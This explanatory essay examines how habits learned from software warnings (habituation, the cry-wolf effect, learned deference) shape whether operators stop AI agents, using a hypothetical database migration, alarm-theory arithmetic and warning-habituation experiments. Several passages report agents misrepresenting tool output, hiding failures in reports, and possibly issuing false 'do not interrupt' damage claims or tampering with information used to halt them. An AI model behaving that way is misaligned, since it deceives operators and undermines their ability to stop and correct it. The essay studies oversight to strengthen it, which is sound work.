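# How habits learned from machine warnings affect whether people stop AI agents

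## Warnings, status messages and the decision to stop an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps. Its operator is the person who supervises it and can stop it, whether a professional engineer or an ordinary user with little experience. Operators learn much of what they know about an agent's work from messages on a screen. They read those messages with habits learned from years of software prompts, workplace alarms and notices not to turn the computer off. Those habits can affect whether they stop an agent that is making a mistake.

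Suppose a company has an agent move its customer records from an old database structure to a new one. Halfway through, the operator notices that some totals look wrong and suspects that records are going into the wrong tables. The screen says "Do not interrupt: data may be lost". If the operator is right, the agent spoils more records every minute it runs. If the message is right, stopping now may leave half the customers in each structure, with no program able to read both. Both could be right. This example is hypothetical, but related failures have happened. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists cases of coding agents deleting companies' live databases.

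### How an operator stops an agent

Definitions of "agent" vary. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act. Wang and colleagues add that autonomy is a matter of degree, which they measure by how much work the agent does between the points where a person takes part. The same model can therefore run under close supervision in one office and almost unattended in another, giving the two operators different chances to stop it.

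In either office the model only produces output, and another program has to act on it. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model emits a request, and the program with access to the email account sends the message. That program can also hold the request back and first show it to a person as a permission prompt, which asks the operator to approve one action before the agent takes it. Developers who build on Anthropic's software can supply a function for this purpose, which runs when the model requests a tool that no earlier rule has approved. In Anthropic's example, the function prints the request and waits for a yes or no. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts of this kind for running commands, modifying files and reaching outside resources.

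A permission prompt appears before the agent acts. The operator of the migration may well have seen one, read the command and approved it. After that, the operator's only remaining control is interruption, which means pausing, redirecting or ending the agent's work before it finishes.

Some operators now see few prompts and control the agent mainly by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the settings for its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, the program asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions in the operator's place. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that several subscription plans now start in auto mode. Enterprise accounts still start in manual mode.

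An operator could easily choose the wrong way to interrupt an agent and believe it has stopped. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, pressing Escape interrupts the agent's current turn, but typing a message and pressing Enter only adds the message to a queue. If the agent is running a tool, it receives the message when the tool finishes. An operator who types "stop" while a migration runs as one long command may therefore not reach the agent until the migration is over. A different key combination sends the message immediately, but if the running command can move to the background, it moves there and keeps running while the agent reads the message. The operator can end a background command from a separate task list or by quitting the program.

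Perez points out that the program around the model is conventional software, so somebody can also halt it more crudely, by revoking its credentials (the passwords and digital keys it uses), closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and calls for interruptibility, which it defines as the operator's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. It says these mechanisms should be outside the agent's reasoning loop and should range from slowing the agent down to terminating it.

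Stopping safely matters because a stop can itself do harm. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a system can be left stopped without causing further harm. The European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase when it requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems. Perez compares an escalator, which a bystander can generally stop without making things worse, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release the gas or pressure that the operators wanted to contain. Standards for machinery therefore distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop that cuts the power afterwards. A database migration can resemble either case. If the database groups all the changes into one transaction, it will automatically undo them if the transaction is interrupted, and little is lost except time. If the agent commits the changes in batches, or writes to two databases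 at once, an abrupt stop can leave the data incomplete or inconsistent. An agent may also have scheduled further jobs or sent instructions to other systems, and these remain after it halts.

So the message on the operator's screen might be true. The operator cannot tell from the wording.

### What the messages are

Three kinds of message matter for the decision to stop an agent. A status message describes what a system is doing and requires no response, such as "Migrating table 14 of 30". A warning is a message that acting or failing to act may cause harm, such as "The new table has fewer rows than the old one". A damage claim is a warning that stopping the system will cause loss or harm.

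On a real screen, a status message can also act as a warning. "Finalising, please wait" is worded as a status message, but most people would hesitate to stop a program that displayed it. A progress bar at 94 per cent might have the same effect without any words.

Operators may also be distracted when these messages arrive. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, use the term "agent micro-wait" for the minutes when an agent is working and its user has nothing definite to do. Some users follow the trace, the running record of the agent's reasoning and steps, while others switch to another task and come back. A message that needs a quick decision may therefore reach someone who has been reading email and has lost track of which table the agent was working on.

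### Ignoring and obeying

Two habits from ordinary technology bear on what the operator does next, and they push in opposite directions.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. It makes people ignore messages, even accurate ones. Someone who has approved two hundred harmless commands, for example, can stop reading the prompts. The related cry-wolf effect is the loss of response to an alarm after many false ones. A person who shows it has come to distrust the alarm, possibly with good reason. Approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as an operator answers many permission prompts, is the form of this problem that most concerns people who work with agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, count it among the reasons why a human in the loop may not provide real oversight. Experiments with people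 supervising agents have begun to measure how large the effect is.

Learned deference is the habit of obeying a machine's messages without checking them, acquired because doing so has usually been safe. For example, when the notice "Do not turn off your computer" appears during a software update, nearly everyone waits, and the update nearly always finishes without trouble. Waiting is sensible because it takes only a few minutes, while pulling the plug might ruin the computer. But people who always wait learn very little, because they never find out what would have happened otherwise and so can't tell whether the notice was true or merely cautious.

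Learned deference overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over other available evidence. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) divide the resulting errors into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows an incorrect direction from the automation. An operator who sees the odd totals and still obeys a false "Do not interrupt" has made an error of commission, even though they would appear to an onlooker to be doing nothing.

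Researchers who study alarms also distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not acting while it stays silent. The formal theory of trust in alarms explains how one can be low while the other is high. An operator may dismiss an alarm when it sounds and still feel safe while it is silent.

### Who sends the message, and what it urges

Each habit's effect on the migration depends on whether the message comes from the agent or from an independent monitor. An independent monitor is another program or model that checks the agent's work and whose messages the agent does not write. The table gives an example of each combination of habit and source.

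| Source of the message | Urges the operator to stop | Urges the operator to let the agent carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | "I may be writing to the wrong tables. Please check before I continue." | "Do not interrupt: data may be lost." |
| An independent monitor | "Alarm: customer records are disappearing." | "Copy in progress. Stopping now will leave tables incomplete." |

An operator worn down by false alarms may dismiss the monitor's alarm, while one in the habit of deferring to machines may accept the agent's claim that stopping it would cause damage. The first pays a message too little attention and the second gives it too much credit, but the agent keeps running in both cases. Knowing only that an agent ran too long isn't enough to tell which habit was responsible. The same person could also have both habits, dismissing an alarm and then waiting for a progress bar a few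 minutes later.

Teaching operators to distrust all machine messages would make them less deferential, but also more likely to ignore messages they should believe. If an agent correctly warns that stopping it will cause damage, an operator who stops it anyway causes that damage. General distrust also doesn't help operators respond to the monitor's alarm, which they should believe. A safeguard against either habit, deferring to warnings or ignoring them, therefore needs to be checked for its effect on the other. Showing fewer warnings, for instance, might restore attention to those that remain, but it might also make people readier to obey a wrong one.

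Agents sometimes stop on their own to ask the operator a question, and Anthropic treats these pauses as a form of oversight, alongside permission prompts and human interruption. A pause is safe by default because the agent waits for a reply, but a habituated operator can undo that protection with a quick "yes, go on". A monitor's claim of damage deserves more weight than the same claim from the agent, provided that the monitor has checked the database. If the monitor reads only the agent's own reports, it isn't really independent and will repeat the agent's mistakes.

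### Fixed and generated messages

People acquired their habits mostly from messages that somebody wrote in advance. In an ordinary program, a programmer wrote "Do not turn off your computer" for a known state, such as when the program overwrites the files that the computer needs to start. The program displays the same words whenever it reaches that step. The notice can still mislead, because cautious programmers may leave it up long after the dangerous moment has passed, or it may remain after the program's design has changed. But someone who understood the program connected the words to a condition, and a tester can check that connection by unplugging a spare machine.

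When an agent claims that stopping it will cause damage, nobody has tested that message beforehand. The model generates it on the spot from its instructions, the results its tools have returned and its own earlier text. The agent may never have checked, for example, whether the database would undo an unfinished migration, or it may have checked and misread the answer. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that misrepresent the output of their tools, give accounts of their reasoning that do not match what drove their actions, and write reports that conceal failures. The claim can be fluent and specific but still wrong.

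None of this requires bad intent, and a false damage claim based on a misread log affects the operator in the same way as a strategic one. Strategic claims are still a possibility to take seriously. Perez stresses that a capable system can work to defeat its own off-switch and can also tamper with the information people use to judge whether to halt it. Damage claims are part of that information.

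A model can describe the actual state of the system, while a fixed notice covers only the states its author foresaw. If it is true, "I have deleted the old index and have not yet built the new one" is more useful than any stock phrase. But the operator's habit of trust developed with fixed notices, and a model can use the same wording in a claim it generates. The interface may not show the difference. In the migration example, the words on the screen could be a stock notice from the database software, a line from the program that runs the agent, or a sentence from the model, and all of these can appear in the same window in the same typeface. Even an alarm from an independent monitor may be generated, because the monitor may itself be a model.

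### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether an operator stops an agent, some much more directly than others. Theoretical work addresses how far a person should trust a warning given its record, not what people actually do. Laboratory experiments can show that repeated warnings cause inattention, but they generally use warnings from ordinary software and test the habit of ignoring them. Field studies follow people among real alarms with real consequences, usually without control over who met which alarm. The closest evidence on obedience comes from experiments with machines that give orders or object to being switched off, though many of the machines are robots and the participants have little of their own to lose. Experiments with people supervising AI agents use the right task, in staged conditions. Usage records from daily work with agents can show when people approved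 or interrupted, but provide little evidence of what they had read or believed at that moment. Incident reports record real damage, but only in cases that went badly enough for someone to write them up. Wang and colleagues count the interaction between person and system among the parts that such reports document least consistently, so the words on the screen are often missing.

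## Theory: how people learn what a warning is worth

To respond sensibly to a warning, an operator needs some idea of how often such warnings are true. Most people get that idea from experience, which can mislead them. Even a good alarm can give so many false warnings that people learn to ignore it, and people can go on believing a false warning of damage for years because those who obey it never find out it was false.

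### Why a good monitor gives mostly false alarms

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how a person or device tells real events from noise. An alarm can sound when there is danger (a hit) or when there is none (a false alarm), and it can stay silent when there is danger (a miss) or when there is none (a correct rejection). How often each occurs depends partly on the alarm's sensitivity, which is how well it separates dangerous cases from safe ones, and partly on its threshold, which is how much evidence sets it off. Designers who lower the threshold get more hits but also more false alarms. They need a more sensitive detector to get more hits without more false alarms.

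The useful number for the operator is the alarm's positive predictive value, which is the probability that there is a danger when the alarm sounds. It equals the hits divided by all the alarms. The negative predictive value is the probability that there is no danger when the alarm is silent. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that operators can estimate these two values fairly well from experience, but not the technical properties behind them. Both values also depend on the base rate, which is how often dangers occur.

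Suppose an independent monitor catches 95 per cent of an agent's harmful actions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of its harmless ones. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 actions produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are true, or about 1.9 per cent, even though most people would call the monitor accurate. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have this problem.

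A higher threshold would make a larger share of this monitor's alarms true, but the monitor would miss more harmful actions. On the usual assumption that the evidence for harmful and harmless actions follows two bell curves of equal width, a threshold strict enough to make half of the alarms true would also make the monitor miss half of the harmful actions.

When the same monitor watches a safer agent, a smaller share of its alarms are true. If a careless agent does harm in 1 action out of 20, half the alarms would be true. If only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the share falls to about 0.2 per cent. In their experiments, Manzey and colleagues kept the same detector and varied the share of true alarms from 10 per cent to 90 per cent by changing only the base rate. So an operator who learned how far to trust an alarm while supervising one agent may be badly wrong about the next agent's alarms.

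### The cry-wolf effect

Research on the cry-wolf effect usually starts from Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms. The effect differs from habituation, which researchers have also studied with brain imaging, in that people conclude the alarm is unreliable. For the monitor described above, that conclusion would be largely correct.

People do not always act consistently on what they have learned about a warning's reliability. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, a pattern known as probability matching. The rest followed an all-or-none strategy.

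Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are true, at least when ignoring a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75 per cent of the time, while a person who answers a random 75 per cent of them is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe a general human tendency to match even when it lowers the reward.

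Manzey and colleagues found less matching. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant and could not check the alarms. By the second half of the session, students answered about 16 per cent of alarms when only 10 per cent were true, and nearly all of them when 70 or 90 per cent were true. The averages looked like matching, but individuals differed widely. Of the 35 students for whom at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly every one. These students had practised with the alarm and then been told its exact error rates, which may explain why more of them chose an all-or-none strategy than in the earlier study.

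The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when Manzey and colleagues let another 80 students check whether an alarm was true. A check took about eight seconds, and the student could not do other work during it. Even when 90 per cent of alarms were false, most students kept checking them, and they made the right decision 98 per cent of the time, but they got less done on their other task. Nearly doubling the time for a check changed little. Adding a third task brought the effect back for some students, with 3 of the 12 who had the least reliable alarm ignoring more than 90 per cent of its warnings. Bliss (1993) had also found in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* that the difficulty of the main task and the urgency of the alarm modestly changed response rates.

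These results are encouraging for monitor designers, but the students' checks always gave the right answer. An operator checking an alarm about a database migration may have to query two databases and still be unsure, which puts them somewhere between the students who could check and those who could not. Finding out whether the effect appears at work requires field data, such as records from air traffic control and hospitals. For public warnings, UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at prompting people to act early.

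### Compliance and reliance

An operator using the monitor in the table has reason to doubt each alarm and equally good reason to relax while the monitor is silent, since silence is correct more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Joachim Meyer, who proposed the distinction between compliance and reliance, argued that a rational operator's compliance should depend only on how often alarms are correct, and their reliance only on how often silence is correct.

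Experiments support the distinction between compliance and reliance, but not the idea that the two are completely independent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. One group had an automated aid that caught all 40 faults but gave 32 false alarms. Another group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

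Misses had no measurable effect on compliance. Students whose aid missed some faults responded to its alarms as quickly as students with a perfect aid, in about 0.4 seconds. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about 1.7 seconds. They also tracked the target worse while the aid was silent, which suggests that they were looking at the gauge instead, even though their aid never missed a fault. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may be so conspicuous that people come to distrust the whole system.

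Those aids were extreme, since each made only one kind of error. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested aids that made both. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, with a red or green light to indicate whether it was there. Making the green light more accurate, from 75 to 95 per cent, did not significantly change how far students followed the red one. But when the red light was right only 75 per cent of the time, students did not rely on the green light either, although it was right 90 per cent of the time. This is hard to explain by false alarms being easier to notice, because on every trial students saw a light and learned whether they had answered correctly. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest people may fear misses more, and so lose confidence in the absence of a warning after any kind of error.

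Manzey and colleagues saw no such spillover in their four experiments, and took this as support for independence. However, they had not designed the experiments to detect spillover, and they changed both predictive values at once, in opposite directions. The other two experiments isolated the two kinds of error, which makes them better evidence. If they are right, a monitor that raises many false alarms leads operators to respond less to its alarms and also to divert attention to rechecking the agent's work when the monitor is silent.

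### When stopping is worth the risk

A damage claim is harder to deal with than an ordinary alarm, because the operator may do harm by believing it or by disbelieving it. A simple rule can make the choice explicit. Let p be the chance that the damage claim is true, D the damage that stopping would then cause, and C the ordinary cost of an interruption, such as lost time. Let q be the chance that the agent is doing harm, and H the size of that harm. Stopping costs pD + C on average, and letting the agent continue costs qH. The operator should therefore stop if

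pD + C < qH.

For the customer-record migration, suppose D is $10,000, H is $20,000, q is 0.3 and C is $200. Letting the agent continue costs $6,000 on average. Stopping it costs the same when p is (6,000 − 200) / 10,000, or 0.58. The operator should stop the agent if p is lower than that and let it continue if p is higher.

An operator who carries over p = 0.9 from ordinary software estimates that stopping will cost $9,200 and lets the agent continue. One who assumes p = 0.1 estimates $1,200 and stops it, even if the two agree about everything else, including the 30 per cent chance that the agent is spoiling records. If the true figure is 0.1, the first operator trusts the warning too much and loses $4,800 on average by not stopping. If it is 0.9, the second trusts it too little and loses $3,200 on average by stopping.

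*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a system without looking at available evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they have seen that evidence and follow the system anyway. The first operator has seen the odd totals and looks like an example of the strong kind. But trust of 0.9 is excessive only if this agent's claims are less reliable than that, so it would be premature to call the operator biased without knowing how reliable they are.

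The size of the damage can matter more than whether the claim is true, and a message like "data may be lost" doesn't include a figure for the damage. If the database automatically undoes unfinished changes, the loss might be $500 of repeated work. The operator should then stop even if the claim is certainly true, because stopping would cost $700 and not stopping would cost $6,000. With these figures, the same holds for any damage D below $5,800.

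Stopping does not undo harm the agent has already done, so H should include only the harm still to come. The rule also leaves out a possible link between the two probabilities. An agent that misidentifies the tables it is writing to may also misjudge whether it can safely stop, so evidence that raises q can also be a reason to lower p.

An operator may also be able to check the damage claim before deciding. The next table assumes that the check is free, instant and always right, and that the operator stops only if it shows the claim is false.

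| Chance that the claim is true (p) | Stop at once | Let the agent continue | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1,200 | $6,000 | $780 |
| 0.58 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $3,564 |
| 0.9 | $9,200 | $6,000 | $5,420 |

The check saves $2,436 at the break-even point, but only $420 when p is 0.1 and $580 when p is 0.9. Real checks take time, and the agent may keep damaging records meanwhile. An operator who already thinks the claim is probably false may therefore do better to stop the agent first and investigate later.

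### What people learn by obeying

The first operator's figure of 0.9 may rest on very little evidence. If obeying the notice "Do not turn off your computer" costs $5 of someone's time and a ruined computer costs $1,000, waiting is the better choice whenever the notice has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being true. Sensible people would therefore wait even if they thought the notice was almost certainly false. Their years of waiting show that waiting cost little compared with a new computer, but this is little evidence of whether the notices were true.

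Waiting also gives people only selective feedback, because they see the result of the choice they made but not of the one they rejected. The update finishes normally whether the notice was true or false, so waiting should not change their estimate of p. It may still strengthen the habit of obeying, because obeying turned out well.

Suppose the operator gives the estimate of 0.9 as much weight as ten tested claims, nine of them true. Six interruptions in a row without damage would lower it to 9/16, or about 0.56, just under the break-even point in the migration example. A thousand obeyed claims would leave it at 0.9, because obeying a claim doesn't test it. People who always ignore alarms also get selective feedback, but theirs is usually better because if an alarm was true, the harm happens and somebody may notice it.

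Manzey and colleagues gave students 100 practice trials in which a buzzer sounded after every wrong decision, and afterwards most students estimated the alarm's error rates quite accurately. *“Good Enough” Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023), a study of 119 people working with simulated robots, likewise found that lower reliability could help people adjust their trust, because they could recognise several wrong cues. An operator who obeys a damage claim gets no feedback like the buzzer and sees no error to recognise.

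The form of the message may add to the problem. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on an earlier review, report that automation bias tends to grow when a system recommends a specific action and when users get no information about how confident the system is in each case. "Do not interrupt" recommends a specific action and comes with no indication of the system's confidence.

This argument about damage claims is a deduction from what people can observe, and some people do learn by accident, as when a power cut interrupts an update and the computer restarts without trouble. But people learn less from testing an agent's claims, even deliberately, than from testing ordinary software's. The model writes each claim anew, so six false claims about one database are weak evidence about a claim about another.

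### When ignoring warnings is rational

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that people who ignore security warnings are making a reasonable decision about their time, although security specialists often blame laziness or ignorance. Security advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is less than the harm it prevents, which is the reduction in the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage an attack does.

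Much security advice takes far more of users' time than it saves. Herley imagines an attack that hits 1 per cent of users a year and takes ten hours of each victim's time. Advice that prevented the attack completely would save the average user less than one second a day. For phishing, Herley uses an estimate that 0.37 per cent of users fall victim each year. If each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is about 2.2 minutes per user per year. A user who inspected web addresses for one minute a day would spend 365 minutes a year to avoid that loss.

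Herley also examined the warnings that browsers show when they cannot verify a site's security certificate, and found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. Phishing sites rarely used certificates, so almost every warning concerned a legitimate site. Those findings describe the web of 2009, but the effort of heeding any warning can be compared with the harm it might prevent.

An operator monitoring an AI agent can reasonably ignore an alarm if checking it costs more than the harm the check would prevent on average. If the operator's time is worth $1 a minute and a check takes five minutes, each check costs $5. Only 1.9 per cent of the monitor's alarms are true, so if a true alarm lets the operator prevent $100 of harm, a check saves less than $2 on average, and the operator can reasonably skip it. If each harmful action costs $20,000, a check saves about $373 on average, and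 the operator should check every alarm even though 98 per cent are false. Checking becomes worthwhile when the harm exceeds about $270. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* illustrates the same comparison. Some villagers stay in bed and feel vindicated when no wolf appears, while the boy protests that a false alarm does much less harm than a missed wolf.

Herley's rule can therefore account for large harms as it does any others, but such harms weaken the further claim that ordinary users understand the risks better than the experts who advise them. Herley reasons that most people who ignore the advice come to no harm, and that users collectively have noticed this. When harms are rare, though, an individual operator has too little experience to notice the risk. If 1 command in 1,000 is harmful, about 82 per cent of operators who approve 200 commands will not meet a harmful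 one, so their experience will be the same as if the commands carried no risk. Each operator would have to approve about 3,000 commands for that share to fall to 5 per cent.

Who bears the losses also matters. Herley observes that banks absorbed most losses from online fraud, so users had little reason to spend time preventing them. An operator who ignores alarms during a migration may likewise save time at the expense of the employer and its customers. Ignoring the alarms could therefore be rational for the operator but bad policy for the company.

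But Herley's demand for evidence also applies to people who want operators to be more vigilant. Herley insists on an estimate of how often an attack succeeds before anyone asks the public to guard against it, and doubts that general advice about very rare attacks can be useful. A company that tells its operators to read every permission prompt should have some estimate of how often the agent's actions are harmful and how much damage they do. Herley would also have advisers drop outdated advice and rank the rest, because people with limited attention will otherwise choose for themselves what to ignore. With a sensible ranking, someone supervising an agent might skim a request to read a file but study a command that deletes a table.

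## Laboratory experiments on repeated warnings

An operator who wants to skim requests to read files but study a command that deletes a table has to notice which one is on the screen, and repetition makes that harder. For about a decade, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance, Jeffrey Jenkins, Brock Kirwan and their colleagues have measured how people's attention changes when they see computer warnings repeatedly. They used brain scans, eye tracking and mouse movements, and recorded what people chose to do. Their experiments concern security warnings, not messages from AI agents.

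### How quickly attention falls

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, measured responses to repeated warnings using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further with later repetitions. Neuroscientists call this decline repetition suppression.

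People may habituate more to security warnings than to images of ordinary software, according to evidence reviewed in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023). The paper also cites a finding that warnings set off more brain activity linked to fear and anxiety, so the response to them may have dropped more simply because it started higher.

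A single session can't show whether attention recovers after a break, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day, participants viewed 260 images in the scanner for three seconds each. Of these, 160 were warnings, such as browser alerts about malware, and participants pressed a button to rate how severe each one was. Each warning appeared four times a day, and half of the warnings changed appearance while the rest stayed the same. The other 100 images showed ordinary software, and 20 of them were new each day so that the researchers could separate the effect of repetition from tiredness.

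An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point. The average fell from 9.1 per viewing on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of 19 per cent. Within a day, each repetition reduced the count by about a quarter of a fixation, so it fell by about 0.76 between a warning's first and fourth appearance. By the first viewing the next morning, the count had risen by 0.37, roughly half of that loss. The net loss of about 0.39 a day accounts for most of the decline over the week.

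Breaks might help less as a warning becomes more familiar. The scans showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days but no significant recovery on the fifth. Vance and colleagues also tested directly whether recovery shrank from day to day, but the eye-tracking result was borderline and the scans showed no significant trend.

The sample of fifteen people is small, but each viewed 800 warnings, which is enough to detect a large effect, though not to show how much people differ. The participants were aged 19 to 29 and came from one American university. Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *I'm trying not to get hacked* that research on security notifications has rarely included people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, who may read them quite differently.

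Fewer eye fixations on a repeated warning don't prove that people ignored it. People need fewer looks to take in a picture they remember, so a participant who barely glanced at a familiar warning may still have known its contents. Habituation may even be useful in some settings, and pilot data in *When Tuning Out Helps* (Guo, Mudgal and Sikolia, 2025) suggest a benefit for warning labels on short videos. Researchers have to give participants a choice to find out whether those who look less also make worse decisions.

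### From attention to choices

Vance and colleagues ran a three-week experiment on students' own phones. Every weekday, the students installed three apps from an online store and ranked them. The researchers had built the store, but the students believed it was unrelated to the study team. Before each installation, the store displayed a warning that listed the app's permissions. The students had instructions to reject any app whose permissions would let it charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They had also passed a quiz on that list.

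The analysis covers 102 students, who saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. Students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87 per cent of the risky apps at the start and 55 per cent after three weeks.

This decline was too gradual to notice from one warning to the next. In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7 per cent. At that rate, the 71 warnings the average student saw would lower the chance of rejection from 89 per cent to 54 per cent. An operator who approves two hundred harmless commands sees more prompts than that, but nobody knows whether the rate is the same for an agent's permission prompts.

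Time away from the warnings helped here too. After a break of a day or more, the odds that a student would reject a risky app were about 2.2 times as high as without one, though the data are compatible with anything from no effect to nearly a fivefold increase. If the pattern holds for agents, operators would be least attentive to prompts late in a long session and regain some of that attention by the next morning.

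Habituation may not be the only cause of the decline. Installing a risky app did not harm any student, so some may have decided that the warnings were false, which would be the cry-wolf effect. Two results are evidence against disbelief being the only cause. Students whose warnings kept changing appearance still rejected 76 per cent of risky apps at the end, although they had no more reason than the others to believe the warnings. In a survey afterwards, students rated their concern about the four forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, even though many had been accepting them. The smaller drop among students who saw changing warnings, from 87 to 76 per cent, could reflect habituation, disbelief or boredom with the task.

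Students stopped responding to the warnings with a fixed design even though the list of permissions changed from app to app. Vance and colleagues also describe a 2013 online experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people a dialog box many times in quick succession, then changed its text. Only 14 per cent noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds.

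This result suggests that an agent's messages may not hold attention just because a model writes each one afresh. A coding agent's permission prompt usually shows a new command in a box of fixed design, much like the students' warnings. An operator can stop reading the box without having decided that the commands are safe.

The students' decision was easier than the operator's in one important way. They needed only three of the ten apps offered each day, so they lost only a few seconds by rejecting a risky one. Stopping a database migration may waste hours of work or leave the data incomplete. But the operator has real customer records to lose, while the students risked little in an experiment designed to be safe. Either difference could matter a great deal, and an experiment about apps can't show which matters more.

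### Warnings that look like routine messages

People can also ignore a warning they have never seen before if it looks like something they often dismiss. Psychologists call this generalisation. It matters for software because design guidelines encourage companies to make all their messages look alike.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested generalisation online with 600 people. Participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. They had ten seconds for each picture and believed that mistakes would reduce their pay. After each picture, a small box reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. Half of the participants saw a security message in place of the score after their first picture, and the other half saw it after their fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 score boxes.

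The researchers compared four messages, with about 60 people in each group. The percentages below follow from the odds they report.

| Message | Resemblance to the score box | Accepted with no score boxes first | Accepted after 14 score boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website wants to know your location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| A website wants to install a browser extension | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% |
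| Open a spreadsheet that contains macros | Slight | 13% | 8% |

Fourteen harmless clicks nearly doubled the share of people who accepted the location request. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the odds of acceptance could plausibly have risen by as little as a fifth or by more than five times. The result for the browser extension is weaker, and the data are barely compatible with no change. But people who got the extension request after 14 score boxes were much more likely to report that they hadn't noticed it than people who got one of the two messages that bore little resemblance to the boxes.

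Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the results. Another 120 participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. Those who had already dismissed 14 boxes responded about as quickly as those who had dismissed none. By contrast, people answered the location request about 1.1 seconds sooner after dismissing 14 boxes. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have become absorbed in the sorting or learned where to click.

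The experiment gives stronger evidence that repetition weakens look-alike warnings than that it leaves distinctive ones unaffected. The four messages differed in what they asked for as well as how they looked. A request to save a program file made little sense during a picture-sorting task, and almost everyone refused it whenever it appeared. People also responded to that request about half a second sooner after 14 boxes. The paper treats this as no change, but by its own figures, a difference that large would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. A cleaner test would show everyone the same request in different designs.

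A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), supports the main finding with two field experiments and another fMRI experiment. Habituation to ordinary notifications again carried over to security warnings, and warnings that looked different or required a different action were less affected. According to the paper, the effect may occur even in people who can consciously tell a warning from a notification. If so, operators who know which of an agent's messages are serious could still respond to the serious ones as if they were routine.

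The agent in the migration example might show "Migrating table 14 of 30" and "Row counts do not match" in the same window and typeface. By the time the mismatch warning appears, the operator would have seen dozens of similar-looking messages that needed no response. These experiments suggest that the operator will pay less attention to the warning than if it had come first, even though they have never seen it before.

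How much less is hard to predict. The score boxes blocked the screen until people clicked, so participants practised dismissing them. Progress messages scroll past without a click, so an operator may learn only to look away. Permission prompts are more like the score boxes because each one stops the work until the operator answers. If an agent uses prompts for everything, its request to delete a table appears in the same box as its requests to read a file. That is a closer resemblance than any in the Batman experiment.

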